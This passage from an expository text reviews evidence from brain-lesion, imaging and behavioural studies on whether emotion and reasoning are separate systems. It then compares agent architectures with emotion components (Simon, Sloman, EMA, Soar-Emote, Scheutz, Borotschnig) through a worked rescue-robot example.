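According to the somatic marker hypothesis, a lack of emotion makes decisions worse. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) looked for a task in which a lack of emotion would help. They studied 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion: eight in the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the ventromedial region, three in the amygdala and four in the insular or somatosensory cortex. They compared these patients with 19 healthy people and seven patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

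Each participant received $20 and decided 20 times whether to keep $1 or invest it on a coin toss. They lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails. Investing therefore returned $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the money, and someone who invested every time had about a 13% chance of finishing with less than $20.

| Group | Rounds invested | Rounds invested after a loss | Rounds invested after a win | Average final sum |
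|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with damage to emotion-related areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy participants | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Patients with other damage | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

The final sums exaggerate the benefit because they include luck in the coin tosses. Each investment gains 25 cents on average, so the three groups' rates of investing would normally produce about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00. The rates are better evidence. All three groups began by investing in most rounds, but the healthy participants and the patients with other damage invested less often as the game went on, especially after losing.

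All 15 patients with damage to emotion-related areas had previously done worse than healthy people on the gambling task, but they did better on the other task. If emotion only disturbed reasoning, they should not have done worse at gambling, and if it always improved decisions, they should not have done better on the other task. A general difference in ability between patients and healthy people cannot explain the results either, because the same patients did worse on one task and better on the other.

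Coin tosses are independent, so an investor who loses one learns nothing about the next, but a loss in the gambling task is evidence about an unfamiliar deck. A person who becomes wary after every loss will therefore learn something useful from the cards and respond to noise from the coin. Shiv and colleagues draw a similar distinction between known and unknown probabilities, but they caution that they do not know whether it explains the difference in results. Similarly, the value of the robot's fear as evidence depended on how often it was a false alarm.

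This explanation does not require two systems. Reducing the entries for losses in Shenhav's single table of values could produce both results, because the robot would accept good gambles more readily and be slower to avoid bad decks. The study is evidence that reactions to loss affect choice, and that brain damage can weaken those reactions without removing the ability to play. It cannot show whether they belong to a separate decision process.

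Damage also helped in a study by Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, which tested 17 people with damage to one side of the medial prefrontal cortex and one with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to win and then bet money on the outcome. The patients' decisions were less biased than those of healthy people. One patient with damage on both sides is too few to generalise from, but the study makes it harder to treat the coin task result as an oddity.

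### Moral judgement

Koenigs and colleagues used moral dilemmas to study conflicts between emotion and a calculation of consequences. They asked six patients with ventromedial damage, 12 patients with damage elsewhere and 12 healthy people to judge 50 imaginary scenarios. In 21, the proposed action involved a "personal" harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people. Another 11 involved less emotional moral choices, such as diverting the boxcar towards one person, and 18 were not moral questions.

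The groups differed only on the personal dilemmas. A ventromedial patient's odds of endorsing the harmful action were 2.8 times those of a healthy person and 3.3 times those of a patient with other damage. The difference came entirely from 13 dilemmas on which the comparison participants disagreed among themselves, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group of people. On these, the odds were 4.7 and 5.4 times as high. For example, if half of the healthy people endorsed an action, odds 4.7 times as high would mean about 82% of the ventromedial patients did.

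Everyone in the ventromedial group rejected the harmful action in the other eight personal dilemmas, for instance abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. Independent raters judged these scenarios just as emotional as the harder ones. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients still knew explicit rules against harming people and in favour of saving lives. In the easier cases these rules were enough to reject the action, but in the harder ones the rules conflicted, and most people's aversion to the harm helped them decide.

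A perturbation would produce this pattern. Deleting the robot's fear ratings makes no difference on a bridge where the planner would turn back without them. It matters only where the planner and the fear component favour different actions and fear had enough weight to change the result. The study is therefore some of the best evidence for describing human decisions with two separate influences, although it included only six patients and some of its comparisons only just reached statistical significance.

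Other evidence supports a role for emotion in these moral judgements. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* reports that other lesion studies agree with Koenigs and colleagues, and that healthy people who sweat more in response to such dilemmas are less likely to endorse the harm. Patients with ventromedial damage do not show this sweating response before they endorse the harm.

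The same kind of damage has the opposite effect in the ultimatum game. One player offers to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers unusually often, although accepting would leave them better off. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger. On their account, the patients have too little social emotion in the dilemmas and too much frustration in the game. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple account based on altered emotional responses will not work. It also notes that the game involves real money, while the dilemmas have no consequences.

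The damage may also affect reasoning about other people. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, patients with ventromedial damage tend to judge attempted and accidental harms by their outcomes and neglect what the person intended. They may therefore have trouble taking account of anything they cannot currently perceive, which a missing emotional reaction would not obviously explain.

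Damage to the hippocampus, a brain area better known for its role in memory, can change moral judgements. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain were less likely than healthy people to approve of sacrificing one person to save several. The patients also sweated more during the task, a sign of emotional arousal. If damage to a memory system can increase emotional arousal, memory and emotion do not change independently in the way Sternberg's test requires.

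### What an injury removes

An injury to a small part of the brain may affect several functions. Maia and McClelland note that ventromedial injuries span a region anatomists divide into nearly a dozen areas. Some of these areas may produce bodily reactions and others may guide choices, and patients may lose both because the areas are neighbours. Researchers have found such a split within the amygdala, where one part controls bodily and reflexive reactions and another controls actions that animals perform for their results. This is good evidence of separate parts, but the boundary divides a structure often associated with emotion rather than separating that structure from the rest of the brain.

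The injury might also impair the ability to combine different considerations. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) discusses a proposal by Amitai Shenhav and Joshua Greene that the ventromedial cortex integrates them into an overall judgement. If it does, Koenigs and colleagues' patients could still have some of the relevant emotional reactions but be unable to give them the usual weight. In the robot, this would be like damaging the connection from the fear component to the arbiter. An observer who saw only the robot's choices might wrongly conclude that the fear component was missing.

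Patients with brain damage live with their injuries for months or years before researchers test them, and their brains can adapt in that time. A robot with its fear component switched off adapts only if someone has programmed it to. Lesion studies can show that a brain area contributes to a decision, which brain imaging alone cannot do, but they rarely show what it contributes.

### Do brain scans reveal two systems?

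Brain imaging lets researchers look for separate systems in healthy people. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen published an influential study, *Separate Neural Systems Value Immediate and Delayed Monetary Rewards*. Fourteen students chose between smaller, earlier sums of money and larger, later ones while a scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, a slow and indirect measure of brain activity.

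Some areas, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was available immediately. Areas at the sides of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex responded to choices regardless of the delay. When an immediate reward was available, these areas were relatively more active if the participant chose to wait. McClure and colleagues concluded that an impatient system and a patient one compete for control, much as in the economists' two-system models.

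But people usually value immediate rewards more, so a brain area that tracks value will look like one that responds to immediacy. With Ainslie's formula and a daily k of 0.05, $20 today is worth $20, while $20 in 30 days is worth 20 / (1 + 0.05 × 30) = $8. An area that tracks the value of any reward would respond more strongly to the $20 today.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007), in *The neural correlates of subjective value during intertemporal choice*, distinguished between the two explanations. Participants chose between an immediate $20 and a later reward whose size and delay varied. Kable and Glimcher used each participant's choices to estimate how much the delayed reward was worth to that person. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with this value. These were among the areas that McClure and colleagues had assigned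 to the impatient system, yet their activity tracked the value of rewards months away. In 2010 Kable and Glimcher also found that activity in these areas did not depend on whether an immediate reward was available.

This is strong evidence against the idea that one set of brain areas values immediate rewards and another values delayed ones, but weaker evidence against two-system models in general. If emotion acts as a perturbation, the brain might compute the two sets of values separately and represent only their total in the areas that Kable and Glimcher examined. Similarly, an engineer who monitored the totals in the robot's arbiter would find a single value for crossing, whether or not a separate fear component had contributed to it.

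Kristen Lindquist and colleagues (2012) combined many imaging studies in *The brain basis of emotion* and found little evidence that fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness consistently activates a brain region of its own. The amygdala, for example, responds to fear, but also to other emotions and to things that are new or important. Lindquist and colleagues concluded that emotions arise from networks whose parts also serve perception, memory and attention.

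In *On the relationship between emotion and cognition*, the neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa (2008) extends this argument to the boundary between emotion and thought. Brain areas usually classed as emotional contribute to attention and learning, and areas usually classed as cognitive respond to emotion. The amygdala is connected to much of the cortex, so it can influence many other processes. Pessoa therefore proposes that behaviour arises from changing coalitions of areas, none of which is purely emotional or cognitive. In Simon's terms, Pessoa thinks emotion and cognition interact too strongly to be nearly decomposable.

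The meta-analysis can't rule out separate processes, because imaging averages the activity of many cells, and two processes can use intermingled cells within one area. Separate operations also don't need separate hardware, as Kersten emphasised. Nor does imaging establish the direction of cause. Koenigs and colleagues point out that activity in an "emotional" area during a moral judgement could be a consequence of the judgement. Scans do make it hard to defend the simple view that emotion happens in one part of the brain and reasoning in another, but the design question is about separate functions, which don't require separate locations.

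### When feelings are intense

Behavioural evidence is more directly relevant to the conflict between a planner and an impulse. In *Out of Control*, Loewenstein (1996) groups emotions with hunger, pain, sexual desire and drug cravings as "visceral factors". These factors feel good or bad in themselves and change how much people want particular things.

Loewenstein argues that the influence of visceral factors, such as sleepiness, changes with their intensity. Someone who is slightly sleepy may sensibly leave work early. At intermediate levels, people start to struggle for self-control, for instance by putting the alarm clock across the room. At the highest levels, a visceral factor can practically prevent decision-making, as when a driver falls asleep at the wheel. The same drive may therefore resemble a perturbation at moderate strength and an override at high strength, so a single fixed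 connection between emotion and reasoning may be a poor model of people.

Intense visceral factors also narrow what people care about. A hungry person thinks mostly about food and gives less weight to other people. Loewenstein expects hunger to make people impatient about meals but not about money, if they cannot immediately spend the money on food. A general rise in the weight on the present would make them impatient about both. The simplest dual-self models cannot reproduce Loewenstein's prediction because their short-run self has one discount rate for everything.

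Much of his evidence consists of striking cases. Phobic people know that the thing they fear is harmless but cannot act on that knowledge. In one case he quotes, a woman who had gained over a hundred pounds since brain surgery told an examiner that she was not hungry. A few minutes later she pushed other patients aside at lunch and ate with both hands, but when the examiner asked again, she still said she was not hungry. Cases like this show that what people say can differ from what drives their behaviour, but we cannot tell from one patient with brain damage how often this happens in healthy people.

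A person can take future emotions into account without feeling them while deciding. In *The Role of Emotion in Economic Behavior*, Rick and Loewenstein (2008) give the example of an investor who imagines how disappointed she would be if a stock fell. When she makes her choice, that disappointment is only a thought about the future. The robot's planner could likewise predict that a route will trigger its fear component, and include this in its forecast, while the fear ratings are low. A correlation between expected feelings and choices is therefore weak evidence for a separate emotion component.

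### Memory load and tired willpower

If deliberation restrains impulses, people should be more impulsive when they are less able to deliberate. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin (1999) tested this in *Heart and Mind in Conflict* by asking students to choose between chocolate cake and fruit salad while remembering a number of either two or seven digits. When the food was in front of them, 63% of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, compared with 41% of those remembering two. When they chose from photographs, there was no clear difference between the groups.

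A two-system model explains this result well, but a single process could too. In the two-system model, remembering the longer number occupies the deliberative system, and real cake is more tempting than a photograph. In a single process, taste might come to mind more quickly than health. Fewer students under a heavy memory load would then get as far as thinking about health, so more would choose on taste alone. The experiment shows that resisting the cake depends on a limited mental resource, but it does not identify what that resource restrains.

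Ego depletion is the claim that one act of self-control leaves less willpower for the next. In a typical experiment, some participants do a demanding task and others an easy one, then all of them do a second task that requires self-control. A 2010 meta-analysis estimated the average effect at 0.62 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen participant from the demanding condition would do worse on the second task than one from the easy condition about 67% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

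Large replications found effects close to zero. Martin Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested 2,141 participants across 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested 3,531 participants across 36 laboratories and found an effect of 0.06 in their main analysis. Neither effect was statistically significant. An effect that small would reduce the 67% to about 52%.

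Models that treat willpower as a stock that runs down, such as that of Ozdenoren and colleagues, have lost much of their experimental support. The replications used fairly short laboratory tasks, so they don't show whether people tire after a day of resisting a strong craving. They also provide little evidence about whether emotion and reasoning are separate, because most of the tasks involved following awkward rules and no strong emotion. The results don't affect the robot, because if an engineer gives it a limited stock of self-control, that stock will run down whether or not people's does.

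### Do the features of two systems go together?

Many dual-process theories describe one kind of process as unintentional, uncontrollable, unconscious and efficient, and the other as the opposite in all four respects. David Melnikoff and John Bargh (2018) object in *The Mythical Number Two* that nobody has shown that these features occur together. Four two-valued features allow 16 combinations. If these theories are right, all but two should be absent or rare. Yet a skilled driver changes gear efficiently and with little conscious thought, but does so on purpose and can stop.

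Emotion is also hard to fit into one column. Mike's fear of the Labrador begins unintentionally, but he is aware of it and can partly control what it makes him do. Someone may deliberately recall an insult to become angry before a confrontation. We therefore cannot conclude that a process is emotional, or that it lacks access to a person's goals, just because it is fast.

Gordon Pennycook and colleagues replied in 2018 that most current dual-process theorists do not expect all the features to occur together. These theorists define deliberation by one or two features, such as its dependence on working memory, and treat the others as typical but not necessary. This answers the objection, but a theory that distinguishes processes only by whether they use working memory no longer predicts that emotion and reasoning will fall into separate categories. It also supports a gradual division as readily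 as a sharp one, since a process can use more or less working memory.

### What this means for a builder

These findings limit what a model of people can assume. The patients' poor results in the gambling task conflict with a model in which emotion only disturbs choice, and their success at investing conflicts with one in which emotion always helps. A model with an isolated fear module would also need to explain why damage to the hippocampus increases emotional arousal. An engineer could still put fear and planning on separate computers connected by a single cable. Evolution had to modify brains that were already in use, but an engineer can choose the connections, label them and cut them one at a time.

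A builder who separates emotion from reasoning can no longer rely on the human evidence to predict how well the agent will perform. If people choose well because emotion affects their memory, attention and values all at once, a robot with only one narrow connection between the two subsystems may not choose as well. The patient studies do suggest a test. An engineer could run the robot with and without its fear component in two environments, one where near misses reveal a hidden danger and one where they are pure chance. If the component helps in the first and does harm in the second, the robot needs an arbiter that can tell the two environments apart.

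## Agents built with an emotion component

Engineers can build emotion and planning as separate components, and researchers have designed such agents since the 1960s. The designs differ in what the emotion component computes and when it affects the decision. Only some researchers compared their agents with versions that had no emotion, so we know more about how to separate the two than about whether doing so helps.

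### Simon's interrupt

*Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (Simon, 1967) answers the psychologist Ulric Neisser's objection that computer programs pursue a single goal, whereas human thinking serves many motives and never quite loses its connection with feeling. Simon was writing about human behaviour, but he described the mind as a serial processor, which does only a few things at a time. A program for walking to the 1400 block calls a program for walking one block, which calls a program for each step, so everything the processor does serves the top-level goal.

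Such a processor can handle several motives without any emotion. It can queue new goals until it finishes the current one. A single goal can also include many criteria, as when a hungry gentleman will eat only roast beef that he has bought legally, and only with a knife and fork. Queuing works if the goals together need a small share of the available time and each one arises early enough, as when hunger begins while there is still time to find food.

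The queue fails when something cannot wait, so Simon added a noticing program that runs almost continuously alongside the main program and can interrupt the processor's current work. It responds to sudden events such as a loud noise, to bodily needs that have passed a threshold, and to memories that provoke anxiety. Once the processor has dealt with the emergency, it may resume the old task or abandon it. Simon held that this interruption mechanism has the properties people usually attribute to emotion.

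Simon's interrupt replaces the agent's goal, whereas an override replaces its action. If the rescue robot is planning a route to the casualties when the bridge lurches, an override would make it reverse, but an interrupt would make it stop planning that route and work out how to get off the bridge. The planner might then find that the nearest safe ground is ahead. This keeps the robot from reversing when the bridge is collapsing behind it, but requires it to spend time planning when it has little to spare.

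### Sloman's layers

Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, acknowledges a large debt to Simon but doubts that a designer needs to include emotion as a part. He conjectures that the human mind has three layers, all working at the same time:

- The reactive layer responds directly to what the senses detect.
- The deliberative layer represents possible actions and asks what would happen if the agent took them.
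- The self-monitoring layer, which he calls meta-management, observes, evaluates and partly controls the agent's own mental processes.

A fast alarm system can redirect all three. It makes mistakes because it recognises patterns but does not reason. It can also learn. A filter protects deliberation from constant interruption, and its threshold can rise when a task is urgent or complicated.

Different emotions depend on different layers. Being startled needs only the reactive layer and an alarm. Apprehension about a risky plan also needs deliberation, because the agent has to imagine the plan going wrong. Humiliation and infatuation involve a partial loss of control over attention, so only an agent with some control over its attention can have them. A lecturer who has made a silly mistake in public may try to prepare the next lecture and find that her thoughts keep returning to the mistake.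 On Sloman's account, this happens because a motive keeps getting past the filter while the self-monitoring layer acts to block it, and it doesn't require a separate humiliation module.

Sloman compares emotions of this kind to "thrashing", which happens when a computer running several programs spends more time switching between them than doing useful work. Damage that limited the computer to one program at a time would end the thrashing, but it would also remove the benefits of running several. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that an operating system needs a thrashing mechanism, and Sloman thinks Damasio made the same mistake when he inferred from his patients that intelligence requires emotion. Their injuries may have damaged a mechanism for controlling attention that people need both to manage their lives well and to have certain emotions.

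The analogy shows that Damasio's inference is invalid, but not that his conclusion is false. Sloman accepts that some emotions, such as aggression in defence of a nest, have important biological functions. Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, argue that a human-like agent would need an emotion mechanism, because without one the designer would have to foresee every conflict between processes and specify a response to it. They also cite experiments in which a good mood improves problem-solving, an effect that neither alarms nor competition for resources explains well.

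Their mechanism is hardly a separate part, though. It connects to every layer, takes a different form in each, and coordinates them all. They also think emotion and cognition are probably inseparable in people. They disagree with Sloman about whether a diagram of the architecture should include emotion as a component, but an engineer could not cleanly remove either their mechanism or the humiliation Sloman describes.

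### Emotions computed from the planner's beliefs

Sloman calls a model shallow if it has a variable labelled "fear" and a few rules linking the variable to behaviour. Appraisal theory gave programmers a way to do better, by deriving emotions from what an agent believes and wants. Jonathan Gratch and Stacy Marsella's EMA, which they published in 2004, is one of the best-known systems of this kind. According to Marinier and Laird, in *Toward a Comprehensive Computational Model of Emotions and Feelings*, EMA assigns each situation a desirability and a likelihood. An undesirable situation produces fear if it is merely possible and dismay if it is certain. If the agent blames somebody for it, the result is anger. The strength of the emotion is

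intensity = |desirability| × likelihood

The rescue robot's planner values a collapse at −28 and gives it a 5% chance, so the robot's fear has an intensity of 1.4. If a new crack raises the chance to 30%, the intensity rises to 8.4. The planner multiplies the same two numbers when it calculates the expected value of crossing. The fear therefore gives the planner no new information, and a planner that treated it as evidence would count the risk of collapse twice.

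The emotion can still change what EMA does, because the agent tries to cope with it. It may act on the situation or change how it views it. *Features of Emotional Planning in Software Agents* (Rank, Petta and Trappl, 2004) mentions a strategy called mental disengagement, in which EMA lowers the utility of the goal responsible for the emotion. People do this too, and EMA models human emotion, but the strategy could be disastrous in a rescue robot. Suppose the robot becomes distressed about casualties it may not reach, and copes by reducing the value of a successful crossing from 12 to 5. Crossing is then worth 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 28 = 3.35, less than the 4 for turning back. The robot abandons the casualties although neither the bridge nor its beliefs about it have changed. A builder who used EMA's method would have to protect some goals from being devalued in this way.

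Implementations of appraisal theory typically represent each emotion with a single component that works like a meter, according to Heriot-Watt University's *Agents and affective systems*. Other designers let emotion arise from a system that keeps several internal quantities within a comfort zone, often with simulated hormones. An observer might reasonably describe such an agent as afraid, but the fear would be a pattern across many variables, so there would be no single component for an engineer to disconnect.

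Marinier and Laird combined EMA's appraisals with a simulated body in Soar-Emote, an extension of the general cognitive architecture Soar. They reject the idea, familiar from science fiction, that emotion is a separate "chip". Yet they also criticise EMA for lacking an independent emotion system, and they gave their own agent one. It works in these steps:

1. Rules in the agent's long-term memory appraise the current situation, including what other agents say and how they look.
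2. A fixed mechanism summarises these appraisals, while the simulated body evaluates its own temperature, exertion, pain and noise.
3. The emotion system combines the two results, giving more weight to the appraisals.
4. The agent perceives the combined emotion, and can then reappraise the situation or do something about it.

Marinier and Laird deny that emotion is a chip, by which they mean that it has to exchange information with thought constantly. Emotion could still have its own mechanisms.

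Their summarising mechanism multiplies the average desirability by the average likelihood, which could cause trouble on the bridge. Suppose the robot faces a 5% chance of a collapse valued at −28 and a 95% chance of getting muddy, valued at −1. Calculated separately, the intensities are 1.4 and 0.95. Averaging first gives 14.5 × 0.5 = 7.25, so adding the prospect of mud raises the intensity to about five times that of the collapse risk alone.

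Marinier and Laird disabled parts of the agent in a simulated game to find out whether each part mattered. Two players throw water balloons to each other, score a point for each catch, and may comment on each other's performance. Each version of the agent played 100 games of 20 rounds with a partner of the same type. Agents without the bodily part ran to catch the balloon more often than complete agents did. Agents without the cognitive part never criticised their partners, because they could not assign blame, but they often criticised themselves. Agents without the social part never said anything.

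These results show that an engineer can remove parts of an agent's emotion component and still have a working agent, and that the effects of the removal make sense. They do not show that emotion improved the agent's play, because Marinier and Laird compared the agents' actions, not their scores. The complete agents may have done worse, since anger could make them refuse to catch a balloon, while an agent with no emotion ran for every throw by default.

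### Separating the planner instead

Rank and colleagues, working in Vienna, made planning the optional part of their agent, which can start, suspend or inspect its planner at any time. The planner has to produce useful partial plans because the agent may stop it early. It also reports which options it has rejected and why. For example, if the planner rejects fording a river because the water is too high, the agent can watch the level and reconsider when it falls.

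Emotion, by contrast, is a process that draws on the whole agent. It evaluates how new and pleasant an event is, how the event affects the agent's concerns, whether the agent can cope, and whether social norms are involved. It then sends interrupts and changes what the agent is ready to do, which may include revising a plan or adopting a new goal. The agent could still react to events without the planner. Removing the emotion process would leave the planner able to search for routes, but without much of its guidance about when to start and what to work on.

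In *Behaviors that emerge from emotion and cognition*, Henninger, Jones and Chown (2003) used different technologies for emotion and decision-making. A connectionist network, made of many simple connected units, models subconscious emotional signals, and a symbolic program makes the decisions. The US Army Research Institute sponsored the work, partly to make simulated agents less predictable. The two parts are easy to tell apart, but the emotional signals influence higher cognitive processes and receive feedback from them. In Simon's terms, the agent is nearly decomposable only if these interactions are weak, whatever technology the parts use.

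In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed an architecture in which a cost module evaluates the states that a separate world model predicts. One part of the cost module is fixed and measures something like immediate discomfort, while another part learns to predict future discomfort. The planner searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. This resembles Hume's view, because the planner's only goals come from the cost module. The robot could have a fixed cost for falling and another for leaving casualties behind, but its planner would never have to resist an impulse, because it would have no competing standard of its own. The design separates values from forecasts rather than emotion from reason, since an engineer could improve the world model without changing the fixed costs.

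### Scheutz's comparisons

Anyone who adds emotion to an agent has to explain why the agent should not use the best available algorithm instead. Scheutz answers in *Architectural Roles of Affect and How to Evaluate Them in Artificial Agents* that a fair comparison should divide performance by the resources used to achieve it. Suppose a planning agent collects 12 units of food using 6 units of energy, while an agent driven by hunger collects 9 using 3. The hunger-driven agent gets 3 units of food per unit of energy, and the planning agent gets 2. Whether that difference matters depends on the application. An animal has to find the food that fuels its brain, but a rescue team with plenty of batteries might prefer the better planner.

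Over about a decade, Scheutz and his colleagues tested simple agents in a simulated two-dimensional world. The agents had to find food to survive and reproduce, and sometimes came into conflict over it. The usual measure of success was the average number of survivors after many generations.

The first experiments tested whether states that work like emotions or drives would evolve. Scheutz and Sloman, in *Affect and Agent Control*, found that simple states such as "hunger" can control agents effectively and are likely to evolve in some competitive environments. They gave agents internal sensors for energy and water and let mutation change how the agents used the signals. In every run, the agents evolved to move more strongly towards food or water as their need increased, which is why Scheutz calls the states hunger-like and thirst-like. Scheutz (2001), in *The Evolution of Simple Affective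 States in Multi-Agent Environments*, extended the method to fear and anger. His later overview reports that fear-like states were likely to evolve but anger-like ones were not. But Scheutz (2004), in *How to Determine the Utility of Emotions*, found a use for "anger" in foraging agents, so the value of an emotion seems to depend heavily on the environment.

In another set of experiments, Scheutz compared emotion directly with planning. He started with a purely reactive agent and added either state variables for needs such as hunger and thirst, or a memory and a route planner. Rank and colleagues report that the agents with affective states were more likely to survive than the planners in some environments. They also did better than agents that had both abilities but merely let them compete. Adding a second system can therefore make an agent worse if its designer neglects the connection between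 the two. Scheutz also found that very simple planning was not worth adding, particularly once he accounted for the processing it required.

In conflicts over food, however, the most successful agents did not use emotion. They decided whether to give way based on how often they had won and lost before. These "adaptive rational" agents left more survivors than any other kind, including agents with lasting mood-like states such as general anxiety. They also beat agents with fixed attitudes, fearful of their own kind and aggressive towards others, at every combination of settings Scheutz compared.

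The results conflict less than they may seem to. Hunger helped when the alternative was a weak planner that used many resources, while anxiety did worse than a record of the relevant facts that used few. Scheutz's overview gives rankings but no survival figures, so it does not show how large the differences were. He also notes that most of the experiments used one overall measure of resource use, which did not separate the emotion machinery from everything else. The planners were primitive even for their time, and a foraging world is much simpler than a rescue.

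Scheutz's later work with robots shows more clearly what a mood could do for a planner. A robot has to decide whether to ask someone for directions, without knowing that the room is too noisy for it to understand the answer. It keeps two numbers between 0 and 1, P for positive affect and N for negative affect, and calculates

utility of asking = (1 + P² − N²) × p × b − c

Here p is the estimated chance of success, b is the benefit of success and c is the cost of trying. Each failure moves N a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards 1. Suppose p is 0.5, b is 10 and c is 3. In a neutral mood, asking has a utility of 2. If the fraction is 0.2 and the mood has no time to fade, four failures raise N to 0.59 and reduce the utility to about 0.26. A fifth raises N to 0.67 and makes the utility negative, so the robot stops asking. It would stop after two failures if the fraction were 0.4,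 and after ten if it were 0.1.

Because the mood fades slowly, it also serves as a rough memory, and some pessimism remains if the robot considers asking again later. This comes close to treating emotion as evidence, since the mood reflects something about the room that the robot cannot measure directly. But the multiplier can reach 2, which would turn a chance of 0.8 into 1.6, so the result is not a true probability. Failures at unrelated tasks also raise N, so a robot that has just dropped a box may become too pessimistic about conversation. Scheutz describes the mechanism as a substitute for accurate records of success when the agent lacks them.

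### Borotschnig's controller

Much of the later research on emotion in agents has been about people's emotions. *Intelligent Agents with Emotional Intelligence* (Zall, Kheyrkhah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 298 studies, of which 32% concerned recognising emotion and 30% expressing it in text, speech or faces. Another 25% dealt with how an agent could appraise events, form an internal emotional state and use it in decisions. Developers train language models without writing an emotion component, so researchers have to search inside the network for anything that plays that role.

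Borotschnig returned to the older approach in 2025 with a design that specifies every step. His main example is an agent in a crowd, with one need for company and another for independence. The controller repeats the following loop:

1. It sorts the scene into a general category, such as "moderately crowded", and records details such as where the crowd is.
2. It compares each need with a target. The gaps produce drives and affect, including pleasantness and arousal, along with preferences among broad policies such as "approach".
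3. It retrieves the most similar past episodes. Their emotional tags contribute to the present affect, and the policies it favoured then gain support according to how well things turned out.
4. It merges the affect from needs and memories. The merged affect adds policy preferences of its own, and the controller combines all three sets.
5. It turns the preferences into probabilities, uses these to score concrete actions, and selects one.
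6. It checks how the action changed its needs, generates new affect, and stores the episode with a measure of success.

A version for the rescue robot might have two policies, advance and withdraw. Suppose it retrieves two equally similar episodes. It favoured withdrawing in one, with a success of 1, and advancing in the other, with a success of 0.4. Memory then contributes 0.5 to withdrawing and 0.2 to advancing. These numbers and those below are invented, and all three sources have equal weight.

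| Source of preference | Advance | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Current needs | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Remembered episodes | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Merged affect | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The controller divides the totals by a number that depends on arousal before it converts them into probabilities. Dividing by 1 gives withdrawing a probability of about 57%, while dividing by 0.1 gives it about 95%. Arousal here determines how much a small difference between the two policies' totals affects the choice, without favouring either policy.

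Borotschnig calls affect pervasive because it is involved in nearly every step of this loop, yet the controller is modular. An engineer could replace the module that categorises scenes or the one that retrieves memories, as long as the new module accepted and produced the same kinds of signal. Many of these modules pass affect to one another, so no single module contains it.

The controller also has no planner to forecast the consequences of actions, as Borotschnig deliberately left out forward models and multi-step reasoning. His design therefore shows how emotion-like control could work without deliberation, but not how the two would work together. A builder who wanted both would have to add a planner and an arbiter.

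Borotschnig also wanted to avoid features that major theories associate with consciousness, in particular with "access" consciousness, which roughly means having information available for flexible use. He set four limits:

- No part may broadcast open-ended internal content for many other parts to use in different ways. Narrow signals with fixed meanings are allowed.
- The controller may not use representations of its own internal states. It can display "fear = 0.8" to an engineer, but it cannot read the display and act on it.
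- It may store episodes with their times, but may not combine them into a life story or an identity.
- Learning must stay within each module, so no process can adjust several modules together.

The first limit comes mainly from global workspace theory, which associates access consciousness with broadcasting information across the mind. The second comes from theories in which awareness requires representing one's own mental state. Sloman's self-monitoring layer would violate the second limit. An arbiter would arguably violate it too if it recorded how often the robot's fear had been right and used that record to decide how much to trust the next alarm. A builder may therefore have to choose between satisfying this limit and treating emotion as evidence. The first and last limits also help keep parts separable, because they require narrow signals and local learning.

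Borotschnig presents the design as a conceptual exploration supported by plausibility arguments, so it is not evidence that emotion makes an agent perform better. He accepts that human emotion involves much more than this loop. He does not claim that the controller feels anything, that meeting the four limits would prove that it feels nothing, or that breaking them would make it conscious.

### Which designs are separable?

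The answers below to the three tests of separateness are judgements based on how each design works.

| Design | Own criteria | Own state | Separate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon's interrupt | Partly: it ranks goals by urgency, but not actions | Yes, levels of need | Yes, by adjusting the thresholds |
| Sloman's alarm system | Yes, learned patterns | Yes, what it has learned | Probably |
| Sloman's humiliation | No | No, only the state of the whole system | No |
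| EMA | No, it uses the planner's beliefs and goals | Little | No, because coping can alter the goals |
| Soar-Emote | Partly, through the body | Little: emotions end with their causes | Removal works; finer changes are less clear |
| Rank and colleagues' agent | Yes, the agent's concerns | Yes, past experience and readiness to respond | The planner is removable, but emotion is not |
| Henninger and colleagues' agent | Yes, its own evaluations | Probably | Depends on the strength of the feedback |
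| LeCun's cost module | Yes, but the planner has none | The learned part only | Yes, for the fixed part |
| Scheutz's mood | No, it only adjusts the planner's values | Yes | Yes |
| Borotschnig's controller | Yes, needs and past success | Yes, stored episodes | Individual modules, but not affect as a whole |

Mood is easy to remove from Scheutz's agent because it does little there. Setting P and N to zero leaves an ordinary expected-utility calculation. In the Viennese agent, emotion interrupts, sets goals and directs planning, so removing it would leave the planner with much less guidance. The more functions a designer gives to emotion, the harder it is to predict what the agent will do without it.

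Simon's interrupt comes closest to giving the emotion component an important job while keeping it separate from the planner. The noticing program can stop any plan, but it needs only one kind of connection to the planner, to send it the new goal. An engineer could give the noticing program a memory like Borotschnig's without adding another connection. A near fall last month would then lower the threshold for alarm on similar bridges. The planner would still have to solve the new problem in time, and it would need its own way to judge whether the interruption was a false alarm.

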